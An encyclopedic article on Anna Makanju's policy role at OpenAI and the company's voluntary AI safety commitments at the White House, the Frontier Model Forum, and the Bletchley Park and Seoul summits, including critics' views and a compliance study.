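# Anna Makanju and OpenAI's voluntary safety commitments at the White House and the AI summits

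## Makanju's role and OpenAI's call for regulation before July 2023

Anna Makanju is an American lawyer who led public policy at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, when governments first asked AI companies for safety promises. OpenAI made such promises at the White House in July 2023 and took part in the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and Seoul in May 2024. One hope is that voluntary promises will help lead to laws. OpenAI is a good test of this because its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the U.S. Senate for regulation two months before the company made its White House commitments.

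A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company that no law requires and no regulator can enforce as such. Breaking one may damage the company's reputation but carries no penalty of its own. A *binding rule* is a law or regulation that a public authority can enforce with penalties. Many of the promises concern *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time, though each agreement defines the threshold differently. *Red-teaming* is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.

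### Career and job at OpenAI

Makanju earned her law degree at Stanford in 2004, then worked for international criminal courts, a U.S. appeals court and the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, according to Stanford Law School's alumni profile *Anna Makanju*. She spent five months as an organiser on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and joined his administration at the Pentagon, becoming chief of staff for European and NATO policy. Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju* lists her later posts, which included director for Russia at the National Security Council, senior policy adviser at the U.S. Mission to the United Nations, and special policy adviser on Europe and Eurasia to Vice President Joe Biden. She moved into technology after the administration changed in 2017. At SpaceX she worked on extending access to Starlink, its satellite internet service, and in 2018 she went to Facebook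 to set policy on election interference and content. She joined OpenAI in 2021 as head of public policy.

Makanju was OpenAI's vice president of global affairs in 2023. The Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju*, a speaker biography from that year, describes her as leading the company's "policy and engagement strategy", which covered its positions on regulation and its dealings with policymakers. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, replaced her in the policy post in August 2024.

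### The campaign in Washington

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Altman was lobbying in Washington. By February 2023 the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, was already calling for ChatGPT to be regulated, as Mollman reported in *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. ‘can be used by bad actors’* (2023). This was unusual for a technology company. The heads of Meta, Amazon and Google had appeared before Congress only after threats of subpoenas.

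The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) is the fullest contemporary account. By the time it was published, Altman had talked about AI with at least 100 members of Congress, and with Vice President Kamala Harris and cabinet members at the White House. In these meetings he demonstrated the product and asked for rules. In January he previewed GPT-4 at an off-the-record breakfast for members of Congress, two months before its release. In May he spent two and a half hours showing ChatGPT to 60 House members over a buffet dinner, and had it draft a bill to name a post office after one of his hosts. He also briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee on AI's security risks. OpenAI coordinated its messaging with Microsoft, its largest investor, before a White House meeting in early May.

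Makanju, who had come to OpenAI from Facebook and by then led a team of five policy experts, explained the company's approach to The New York Times. "We don't want this to be like previous technological revolutions," she said. She said Altman had long believed in engaging regulators early and was accepting as many meetings with them as he could. She traced the idea to the mission statement OpenAI published in 2018, which promised to put safety first and so, in her view, implied a role for regulators. OpenAI presented the effort as a lesson from the industry's past mistakes, and lawmakers were thinking mostly of the mistakes made with social media.

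It is harder to say how much of the campaign was Makanju's. The Times put Altman at the centre and credited him with initiating meetings. Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a later article about Lehane, described Makanju as "largely responsible" for the educational road show and the charm offensive. A former Biden official told Lapowsky that she was "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety." A former Obama official said she was trying to get OpenAI an audience and to have people see it as constructive. The two descriptions are compatible, and neither is evidence of which rules she favoured.

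TIME put Makanju on its first list of influential people in AI on 7 September 2023, and Fast Company profiled her four days later. The Washington Post credited her in a January 2024 headline with turning Altman into "the avatar of AI." *Makanju featured in Fast Company on generative AI technology* (Makanju, 2023) is a notice published under her own name on the website of the Atlantic Council, the think tank where she was a nonresident fellow. Its flattering summary of the Fast Company article describes her as an advocate who promoted the benefits of generative AI while working with governments to reduce its risks.

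### The Senate testimony of 16 May 2023

The campaign was most public when Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He said government intervention "will be critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful" AI systems (Fortune, 2023). Makanju sat behind him. Her presence fits her job, but it does not show that she wrote the proposals, which Altman submitted under his own name.

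The central proposal was a licensing regime. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman said the government should consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain threshold of capability. Companies developing these models would have to meet safety requirements, including testing them internally and externally before release and publishing the results. Many kinds of experts and organisations could help write the standards and keep updating them, since a fixed list would soon be out of date. He also asked policymakers to consider extending licensing globally, possibly with an intergovernmental body to oversee it.

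At the hearing itself, Altman was more specific about enforcement. He proposed a U.S. or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards," SecurityWeek reported. He argued that an agency could also react faster than Congress. Six days later, he outlined an international version in a blog post, which Newman, Miller and Hughes described in *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators* (2023). A body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Most AI systems would fall below the threshold for its oversight.

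Together, the proposals would have worked roughly as follows. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would apply to the agency for a licence, test the model in-house, submit it to outside testers and publish the results. The agency would grant the licence if the model met the current standards. If the developer later fell short, the agency could withdraw the licence, and the developer would no longer be allowed to offer the model.

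Altman left the difficult parts open. His written testimony would have allowed either licensing, which requires a developer to wait for the state's approval, or registration, which may require only that the developer tell the state what it is doing. He did not specify a measure of capability for the threshold or say what test result should block a release. None of his three recommendations to the government dealt with liability for harm, which the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had described in his opening remarks as possibly the most powerful tool available.

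The testimony also described OpenAI's existing safety work. Altman wrote that the company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before its release. Outside experts red-teamed it for false statements, hateful content, disinformation and information about weapons. The Alignment Research Center, an independent research group, did a preliminary evaluation of whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously, and security researchers had early access to test its abilities in their field. Altman reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99% of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallowed. All of this work was voluntary, and the figures were OpenAI's own. A licence would have made much of the testing a condition of release.

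### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

The European Union was already negotiating a binding law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. The bill sorted uses of AI by risk, and systems classed as "high risk" would face strict duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. Five weeks after the Senate hearing, Perrigo revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) what OpenAI had been telling European officials about the bill. TIME published the story, which drew on documents it had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests.

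Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that general-purpose systems would be classed as high risk. A Commission source recalled that OpenAI feared "overregulation" but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like." In September the company sent a seven-page White Paper setting out its view of good regulation. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, while granting that customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also been lobbying to reduce the obligations on large providers, arguing that the heaviest should fall on companies that chose to apply AI in risky settings.

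The main requests, and their fate in the text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023, were these:

| Provision under discussion | What OpenAI asked for | Parliament's text |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk | No high-risk status by default | Wording gone; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models," powerful systems trained on large quantities of data |
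| An amendment making generative AI high risk if its output could pass for authentic human work | Deletion, with reliance on the duty to label AI content | Amendment absent |
| Education and employment as blanket high-risk areas | Exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions or have no material effect on them |

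OpenAI also wanted permission to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment. This request is easy to defend because a slow approval process can leave a known fault in place. OpenAI's other requests would have spared the company obligations.

"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo. It is less clear that OpenAI's requests were the reason. Larger companies with longer experience in Brussels were pressing in the same direction, and the documents show requests and outcomes but not what persuaded the legislators. Under Parliament's text, providers of foundation models, including OpenAI, would still have to assess risks, prevent the generation of illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training data. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had supported making foundation models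 a separate category.

OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views in September 2022. It said it had described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the then-current draft, and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since. It also said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. In its reply, OpenAI did not deny seeking the amendments.

Perrigo does not mention Makanju or name the three employees at the Brussels meeting. Makanju had been OpenAI's head of public policy since 2021, so the White Paper probably fell within her department. It is not known whether she wrote it, approved it or argued against parts of it.

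The White Paper is partly consistent with the Senate testimony. OpenAI wrote it two months before ChatGPT came out, about a weaker model than those Altman later wanted licensed. A company could also honestly oppose a law that covers every general-purpose system by default and favour a licence for only the most capable ones. But the tension continued in May 2023, the month of his testimony, when Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the AI Act and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He withdrew the warning on 26 May. By then the model at issue was GPT-4, and legislators were about to vote on the Act.

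### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accused OpenAI of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes the rules to suit itself at the public's expense. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that licensing and testing requirements could favour established AI companies like Altman's. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said. In comments that Newman and colleagues quoted, Emily Tucker of Georgetown's Center on Privacy & Technology went further and said that Altman wanted to "co-opt the regulatory process" to preserve a concentration of wealth and power.

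The exemption for systems below the threshold answers part of this concern, because a small firm building an ordinary product would never need a licence. But a firm trying to build the most advanced systems would need one just as it became a rival to OpenAI. How much that mattered would depend on the cost of the testing and where the agency set the threshold, and Altman had specified neither.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now had a different complaint, based on the White Paper. He told Perrigo that OpenAI told politicians to regulate it and boasted of its safety measures, but refused when anyone proposed making those measures a legal minimum. He summed up the message as "trust us to self-regulate." Later events fit his reading better than the claim that OpenAI wanted a licence to shut out competitors. Altman backed away from licensing, and in May 2025 he was among the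 executives who urged senators to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong recorded in *Transcript* (2025). A company that badly wanted a licence as a barrier to entry would have had reason to keep asking for one. However, Leufer's reading is based only on OpenAI's comments on one draft law, and some of those comments, such as the one on safety updates, were sensible.

Other critics thought the talk of catastrophe served the company by drawing attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Newman and colleagues that existential threats deserved attention but could not be a reason to put off regulating "the AI that is here now."

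These critics targeted Altman or OpenAI. In her comments to the Times, Makanju discussed access and timing but did not defend any particular rule.

Governments were not waiting for legislation. Blumenthal had told the witnesses that the industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress" and that he hoped for the kind of voluntary action that had been missing from social media, according to the hearing record, the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Altman wrote that OpenAI looked forward to working with the Biden administration "to announce meaningful steps" against the risks. On 24 May he met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two rival AI developers. They discussed, among other things, voluntary actions that the companies were considering.

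## July 2023: the White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Each sent an executive to meet President Biden that day. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, rather than Makanju, according to Yao's *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (2023). Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete." A White House official told reporters that the pledges did not remove the need for legislation, which the administration was also discussing with Congress, according to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023).

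### The eight commitments

The companies all agreed to the same text, which OpenAI posted on its website. The commitments come under three headings: safety, security and trust.

Under safety, the most detailed promise was about red-teaming. OpenAI undertook to have both its own staff and outside experts red-team every major new model it released to the public. They were to pay particular attention to five things:

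- help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- hacking ability
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and physical machinery
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- harms to society, such as discrimination

OpenAI also promised to publish its testing procedures and to support research into how models reach their decisions. But models did not have to pass the tests before release, so the company could have found a serious danger, reported it and released the model anyway without breaking this promise. Under the licensing system that Altman had proposed in May, an agency could have refused to allow the release.

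Under the other safety commitment, OpenAI agreed to work toward sharing information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. It also agreed to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards.

The security commitments dealt with theft and hidden flaws. *Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. OpenAI promised to store unreleased weights securely, limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. It also promised to reward outsiders who reported unsafe behaviour or other weaknesses in its AI systems, either through new bounties and contests or by adding those systems to its existing bug bounty programme.

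Four commitments came under the heading of trust. OpenAI promised to develop watermarks or provenance data, which record where a file came from, for AI-generated sound and images, but not for text. It would also develop tools to check whether its own system had made a given file. For each significant new model, it would publish a report on capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety evaluations and effects on society. The last two promises were much vaguer. OpenAI would prioritise research on societal risks, which included "empowering trust and safety teams" and protecting children. It would also support the use of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students, workers and citizens to understand and benefit from the technology.

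### Scope, aim and term

Three clauses at the top of the document determine how far these promises bound the companies. Under the scope clause, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for image generation. GPT-4, the best model OpenAI then sold, was therefore outside those commitments on the day the company made them.

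Suppose OpenAI had released a cheaper chatbot model that autumn, weaker than GPT-4 overall and no better than DALL-E 2 at making pictures. The commitments would not have required red-teaming, special protection of the weights, a bounty, a watermark or a public report for that model. OpenAI would still have been committed to the information-sharing forum, research on societal risks and work on social problems, because those commitments applied whatever it released, but none of them required anyone to examine the new model. Because the comparison was with GPT-4's overall capability, a specialised model that was better at biology could also have been exempt if it was worse at most other things.

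Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out these gaps in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). He also gave the best defence of the clause, arguing that the seven companies included most of those able to build a frontier model, while so many companies could build narrower systems that getting pledges from them all would be nearly impossible.

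The wording left it unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If the frontier moved, the commitments might not cover the best model of a company in second place. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the benchmark to the company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. The new wording fixed the problem for second-place companies but still would not have covered the cheaper chatbot. OpenAI's website carries the July version.

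The second clause describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime." This is the closest the document comes to a promise about legislation, but no company promised to support a bill, and a "policy regime" could consist largely of further voluntary arrangements.

Under the third clause, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force." This presents the promises as a placeholder for law. In September, the White House similarly called them "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). But the clause does not specify whose regulations would count, or whether a law on watermarking alone would end only the watermarking promise. It also gives a company no reason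 to push for faster regulation, and a signatory lost nothing by waiting if the pledges cost less than regulation would.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The White House released that statement in July 2024, when Apple became the sixteenth signatory.

### Makanju's statement of 21 July

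In OpenAI's announcement, Makanju said that governments in many countries were considering laws on the most capable AI models, and that the commitments added "specific and concrete practices" to that debate. She described the announcement as part of OpenAI's continuing work with governments and civil society.

The statement connects the commitments to legislation only as material for debate. Legislators could treat the practices as a draft of future legal duties or cite them as proof that the companies were already doing enough. Makanju did not favor either use, say that the practices should become law, or repeat Altman's call for licensing. In the unsigned part of the announcement, which was just as noncommittal, OpenAI said it would keep refining its own governance practices and invest in research that could "help inform regulation."

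Makanju's statement is weak evidence of either support for or opposition to binding rules. She contributed three sentences to an announcement about voluntary action that the White House had coordinated, and a demand for a particular law would have been out of place.

Her description of the practices as "specific and concrete" suits some of them, such as limiting access to model weights, which a company either does or does not do. It does not suit "protecting children," a phrase from the commitment that Wang and colleagues singled out as the clearest case of vague drafting.

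### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a new industry body of the kind the information-sharing commitment required. Their joint announcement, published as Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, does not mention the White House commitments but overlaps with them. One of the Forum's three areas of work was sharing safety information among companies and governments. Its list of social problems that AI might help to solve matches the last White House commitment almost word for word. The companies had probably been planning the Forum while they negotiated the commitments, since four large companies are unlikely to have designed it in five days.

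The signatories could join a body instead of creating their own. Wang and colleagues judged that, by the end of 2024, every signatory had met this part of the commitment by joining a consortium run by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body.

The Forum had four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support socially useful applications. To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint work. The Forum originally defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the most advanced existing models, which, taken literally, no existing model could do. Its current, more workable definition covers any model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, according to the Frontier Model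 Forum's *Our mission*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six.

Makanju spoke for OpenAI at the launch. She said that achieving the benefits of advanced AI "requires oversight and governance" and that it was vital for AI companies to "align on common ground" and develop adaptable safety practices. She did not say who should provide that oversight. She named only the companies and the Forum, and this time she did not mention new laws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 lists Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as the company's board member, and does not list Makanju on the board.

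The Forum is small and funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Chris Meserole, previously at the Brookings Institution think tank, has led it since October 2023. The Forum describes itself as a non-profit that does not lobby, though it responds to government consultations and testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026.

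The Frontier Model Forum's work consists mostly of publications. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, on subjects such as red-teaming, biological risk and the security of AI agents. In November 2026 the Forum added a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

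The Forum also runs the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The fund pays independent researchers to develop ways of testing models. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The Forum took over administering the fund in 2025, when the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that had been doing so, began winding down.

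OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) called the fund "an important part of fulfilling" the founders' White House commitment to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. That was a generous reading, because the commitment called for bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses in a company's own systems, and the fund gives research grants. Those grants may still do more for safety in the long run.

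The Frontier Model Forum's members did not sign an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities until March 2025, 20 months after the launch. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had since shared such material, including collections of techniques for bypassing safeguards. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies shared or how quickly. Further channels that would include governments were still only planned, although the White House text had referred to sharing "among companies and governments" from the start.

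The founders also promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, first in July 2023 and again in October. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still said that academics and members of civil society would sit on one. By September 2026 the page no longer mentioned an advisory board.

### Early reactions

Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, called the commitments "a valuable first step" but said they "must lead towards future binding regulations." His main objection was to the White House's statement that companies would release model weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered," which he called "a gaping hole." Once a model's weights are released, anyone can modify it to remove its safeguards. Meta had released Llama 2 that month, and an uncensored version appeared within a day. The commitment protects only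 unreleased weights, so a company could satisfy it and then release them. This mattered less for OpenAI, which did not release GPT-4's weights.

Other critics concentrated on enforcement. In *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, Morar and Trivedi (2023), of the think tank New America, gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent" but found the text vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. They wanted deadlines, independent audits and agreed consequences for failure. They also noted that the term clause might keep the promises in force for years, because American legislation could take a long time. Fist, in his comments for CNAS, similarly wanted companies to have some way of proving that they had met a commitment, since a company can do something on paper without doing it well enough to reduce a risk, especially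 in security.

Linda Griffin, who runs public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, was harsher. *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) dismissed the commitments and the Forum together as a "handshake agreement" that the companies would probably break, as technology firms had broken their own rules for decades. She objected that academics and civil society groups had almost no part in the drafting. Her complaint that red-teaming lacked independent experts was less fair, because the commitments do require such experts, although each company can choose its own.

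The Forum drew a separate objection about incentives. Rumman Chowdhury, who headed the non-profit Humane Intelligence, said in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) that relying on AI developers to understand the harms of their models was like "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change." Chowdhury wanted a governance body that included companies but did not depend on their goodwill. One model was the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. A trust controls the board's money, and its decisions bind the company. Still, Chowdhury thought that "any attempt at creating a collaborative organization" was a step in the right direction. The Forum has never claimed the powers of a regulator, so comparing it with the Oversight Board means expecting more than its founders offered. But the missing advisory board supports part of the criticism,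 since it was the only planned body on which outsiders would have had a regular seat.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. The Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not identify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The most thorough check came two years later from Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford.

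The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

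OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%. The average was 53%, and Apple was last with 13%.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 67% | 23% |
| Third-party reporting of flaws | 100% | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 64% |
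| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 35% |

Model-weight security was the weakest area. The paper gives its average as 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The figures differ because the paper gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, a score of zero in one place and full marks in the other. The average for watermarking is misleadingly high because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

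OpenAI lost its five points on insider threats, model limitations, appropriate uses, empowering trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand AI. It may well have had a programme against insider threats and kept quiet about it, as security teams often do, since it had not promised to publish the details. But it had promised to report limitations and appropriate uses, so a lack of published evidence on those two is itself a shortfall.

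The method could also inflate scores. The researchers gave credit for reasonable steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A company's own documents also cannot show how well it carried out a test, so OpenAI's 100% for red-teaming means only that it published evidence of internal and external testing across the listed risks.

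The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else. They were also the companies with the most advanced models and large safety teams, so the Forum may not explain the gap. Most of them received a point for sharing information on risks because they belonged to the Forum.

These scores don't measure whether the commitments changed what OpenAI did. Outside experts had red-teamed GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the company promised such testing. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that a White House official had said some of the commitments would change existing practice, but nobody recorded a baseline for measuring the change. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making future commitments report after six months on what they had done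 to meet each one.

The scores also stop at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026 even the industry's leaders in safety practices were retreating from earlier commitments. That finding covers safety promises in general and is based on different criteria, so it cannot be used to update OpenAI's 83.3% score.

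## The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, November 2023 to May 2024

Three months after the White House commitments, the British government also sought promises from AI companies. It hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, a country house near London, on 1 and 2 November 2023, and co-hosted a second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park

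The summit's best-known result, the Bletchley Declaration, was an agreement among governments. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed it along with the European Union, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*. They affirmed that the creators of powerful AI systems are responsible for making them safe and promised to work together on the risks. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also describes the declaration as an agreement of the "countries attending." OpenAI nevertheless called itself a signatory in a post about the February 2025 Paris summit.

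OpenAI's part was to publish its safety policies and join a statement on testing. Seven companies published policies on 27 October after a request from the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. She had asked about the nine areas listed in the government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), including red-teaming, protection of model weights and controls on training data.

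On the second day, a session of AI companies and the leaders of ten countries and the EU produced a statement on testing. It covered *pre-deployment testing*, in which a government institute or another outside body examines a model before its public release. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models and agreed that tests should take place both before and after release. They set no date, named no model and did not specify what access a company would give. They also described governments as having a growing role in testing models "developed within their countries," which for OpenAI's models meant the United States, not Britain.

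The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, presented this as a landmark agreement to test new models before release. Perrigo found it "light on details." Sunak did not say whether governments would receive the models themselves or could only send them questions. He also did not explain what the deal added to his June 2023 announcement that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models.

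Nobody at the summit tried to negotiate enforceable rules. Donelan chaired a discussion of the companies' policies. In its summary of that discussion, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) called the policies "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that rules shaped by the industry would entrench its interests.

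Altman attended the summit for OpenAI. The British government named the companies in the testing session but not their representatives, and no known record shows Makanju attending or speaking at the summit. OpenAI's submission was in her area as head of global affairs, but nothing shows what she contributed to it.

### What OpenAI submitted

In its submission, OpenAI (2023) described its existing safety work and made several new promises. It reported that outside experts had found GPT-4 could shorten research into dangerous weapons, sometimes by several hours, but that access to the model was not enough on its own to produce one. The model performed poorly at building tools to exploit software flaws. The Alignment Research Center found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources.

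OpenAI also described a joint board with Microsoft that had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. The board decided only on releases, not on whether to train a model.

The main new promise was a *safety framework*, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework would cover cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy, and it published the first version in December 2023. OpenAI also planned to give 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023 to a team called Superalignment, which had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The 20% commitment was the most measurable promise in the document, though OpenAI worded it as a plan.

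### Makanju's interview at Davos

Makanju explained her views on regulation at greater length in an interview at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2024. The Forum broadcast it on its podcast, *Radio Davos*, in February. Asked about OpenAI's approach to governing AI, she said the one thing the company was "very confident in" was the need for a global regime on catastrophic risk that included every country. Like Altman, she took the International Atomic Energy Agency as the model.

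That agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Makanju imagined an AI equivalent with both functions. It would develop "very specific guardrails" to prevent a model from causing specific harms. Countries that adopted the guardrails would share in the benefits, perhaps through access to computing power or models tailored to their needs. She was "relatively optimistic" about an agreement because the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to agree on nuclear inspections during the Cold War.

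Her interviewer, Robin Pomeroy, objected that the dangers of nuclear power are well understood while those of AI are not. Makanju agreed that the discussion had so far been "fairly theoretical" and said OpenAI's Preparedness team was trying to make the risks more specific. The comparison is also weak because inspectors can weigh and count nuclear material, whereas a model is a file that can be copied in secret.

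For all other uses of AI, Makanju preferred the approach of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which told each federal agency to work out rules for its own field. She did not want one regime to cover them all.

Pomeroy also asked whether the members of the Frontier Model Forum had banded together to avoid regulation. Makanju said the Forum's work would inform regulation, because governments needed to know where to set thresholds and the companies knew most about their own models. "I don't think anyone should trust companies to self-regulate," she added. She thought the regulatory burden should fall on companies that could afford the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars needed to build a next-generation model. She called the charge of regulatory capture a "lose-lose," since critics would accuse a company of avoiding consequences if it opposed regulation and of trying to shut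 out competitors if it asked for some.

These are the clearest statements Makanju is known to have made in favour of outside control. In most of them she said "we" and gave OpenAI's position, but she presented her distrust of self-regulation as her own view. She did not mention licences or penalties. She called it "remarkable" that so many countries had agreed on a law as complex as the EU AI Act, but withheld judgement on it until she had seen the details. Pomeroy did not ask about OpenAI's lobbying on the bill.

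### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had expanded its list to 20 names by 7 February 2025.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out three intended outcomes. Companies would identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They would be accountable for doing so, with clear responsibilities and enough resources, and they would be open about their approach with outsiders, including governments. The commitments cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, whereas the White House text of July 2023 had left out models that only matched the existing frontier.

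The central mechanism was the *risk threshold*, a level of danger, fixed in advance, at which a company must add safeguards or stop. It was meant to work as follows:

1. The company defines the thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate." It explains how it chose them and gives examples of intolerable risks.
2. It tests each model before release, and during training where appropriate, to see how close the model is to a threshold.
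3. If a model reaches one, the company adds safeguards and judges how much risk remains.
4. It continues developing or releasing the model only if the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it does not develop or release the model "at all."

Each company had to publish a safety framework containing these elements before the Paris summit. OpenAI had published its own five months before Seoul, so the deadline required little new work. In OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which it issued just before the Paris summit, the company described the rules then in force:

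| Risk remaining after safeguards | Could OpenAI continue development? | Could OpenAI release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or below | Yes | Yes |
| High | Yes | No |
| Critical | No | No |

These were real limits on development and release, which the White House commitments had lacked. But OpenAI set the levels and did the scoring. The Seoul text gave no outside body the power to check a score or block a release. It also let companies withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm from publishing it would outweigh the benefit to society. In that case they were still supposed to share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments, but again only "as appropriate."

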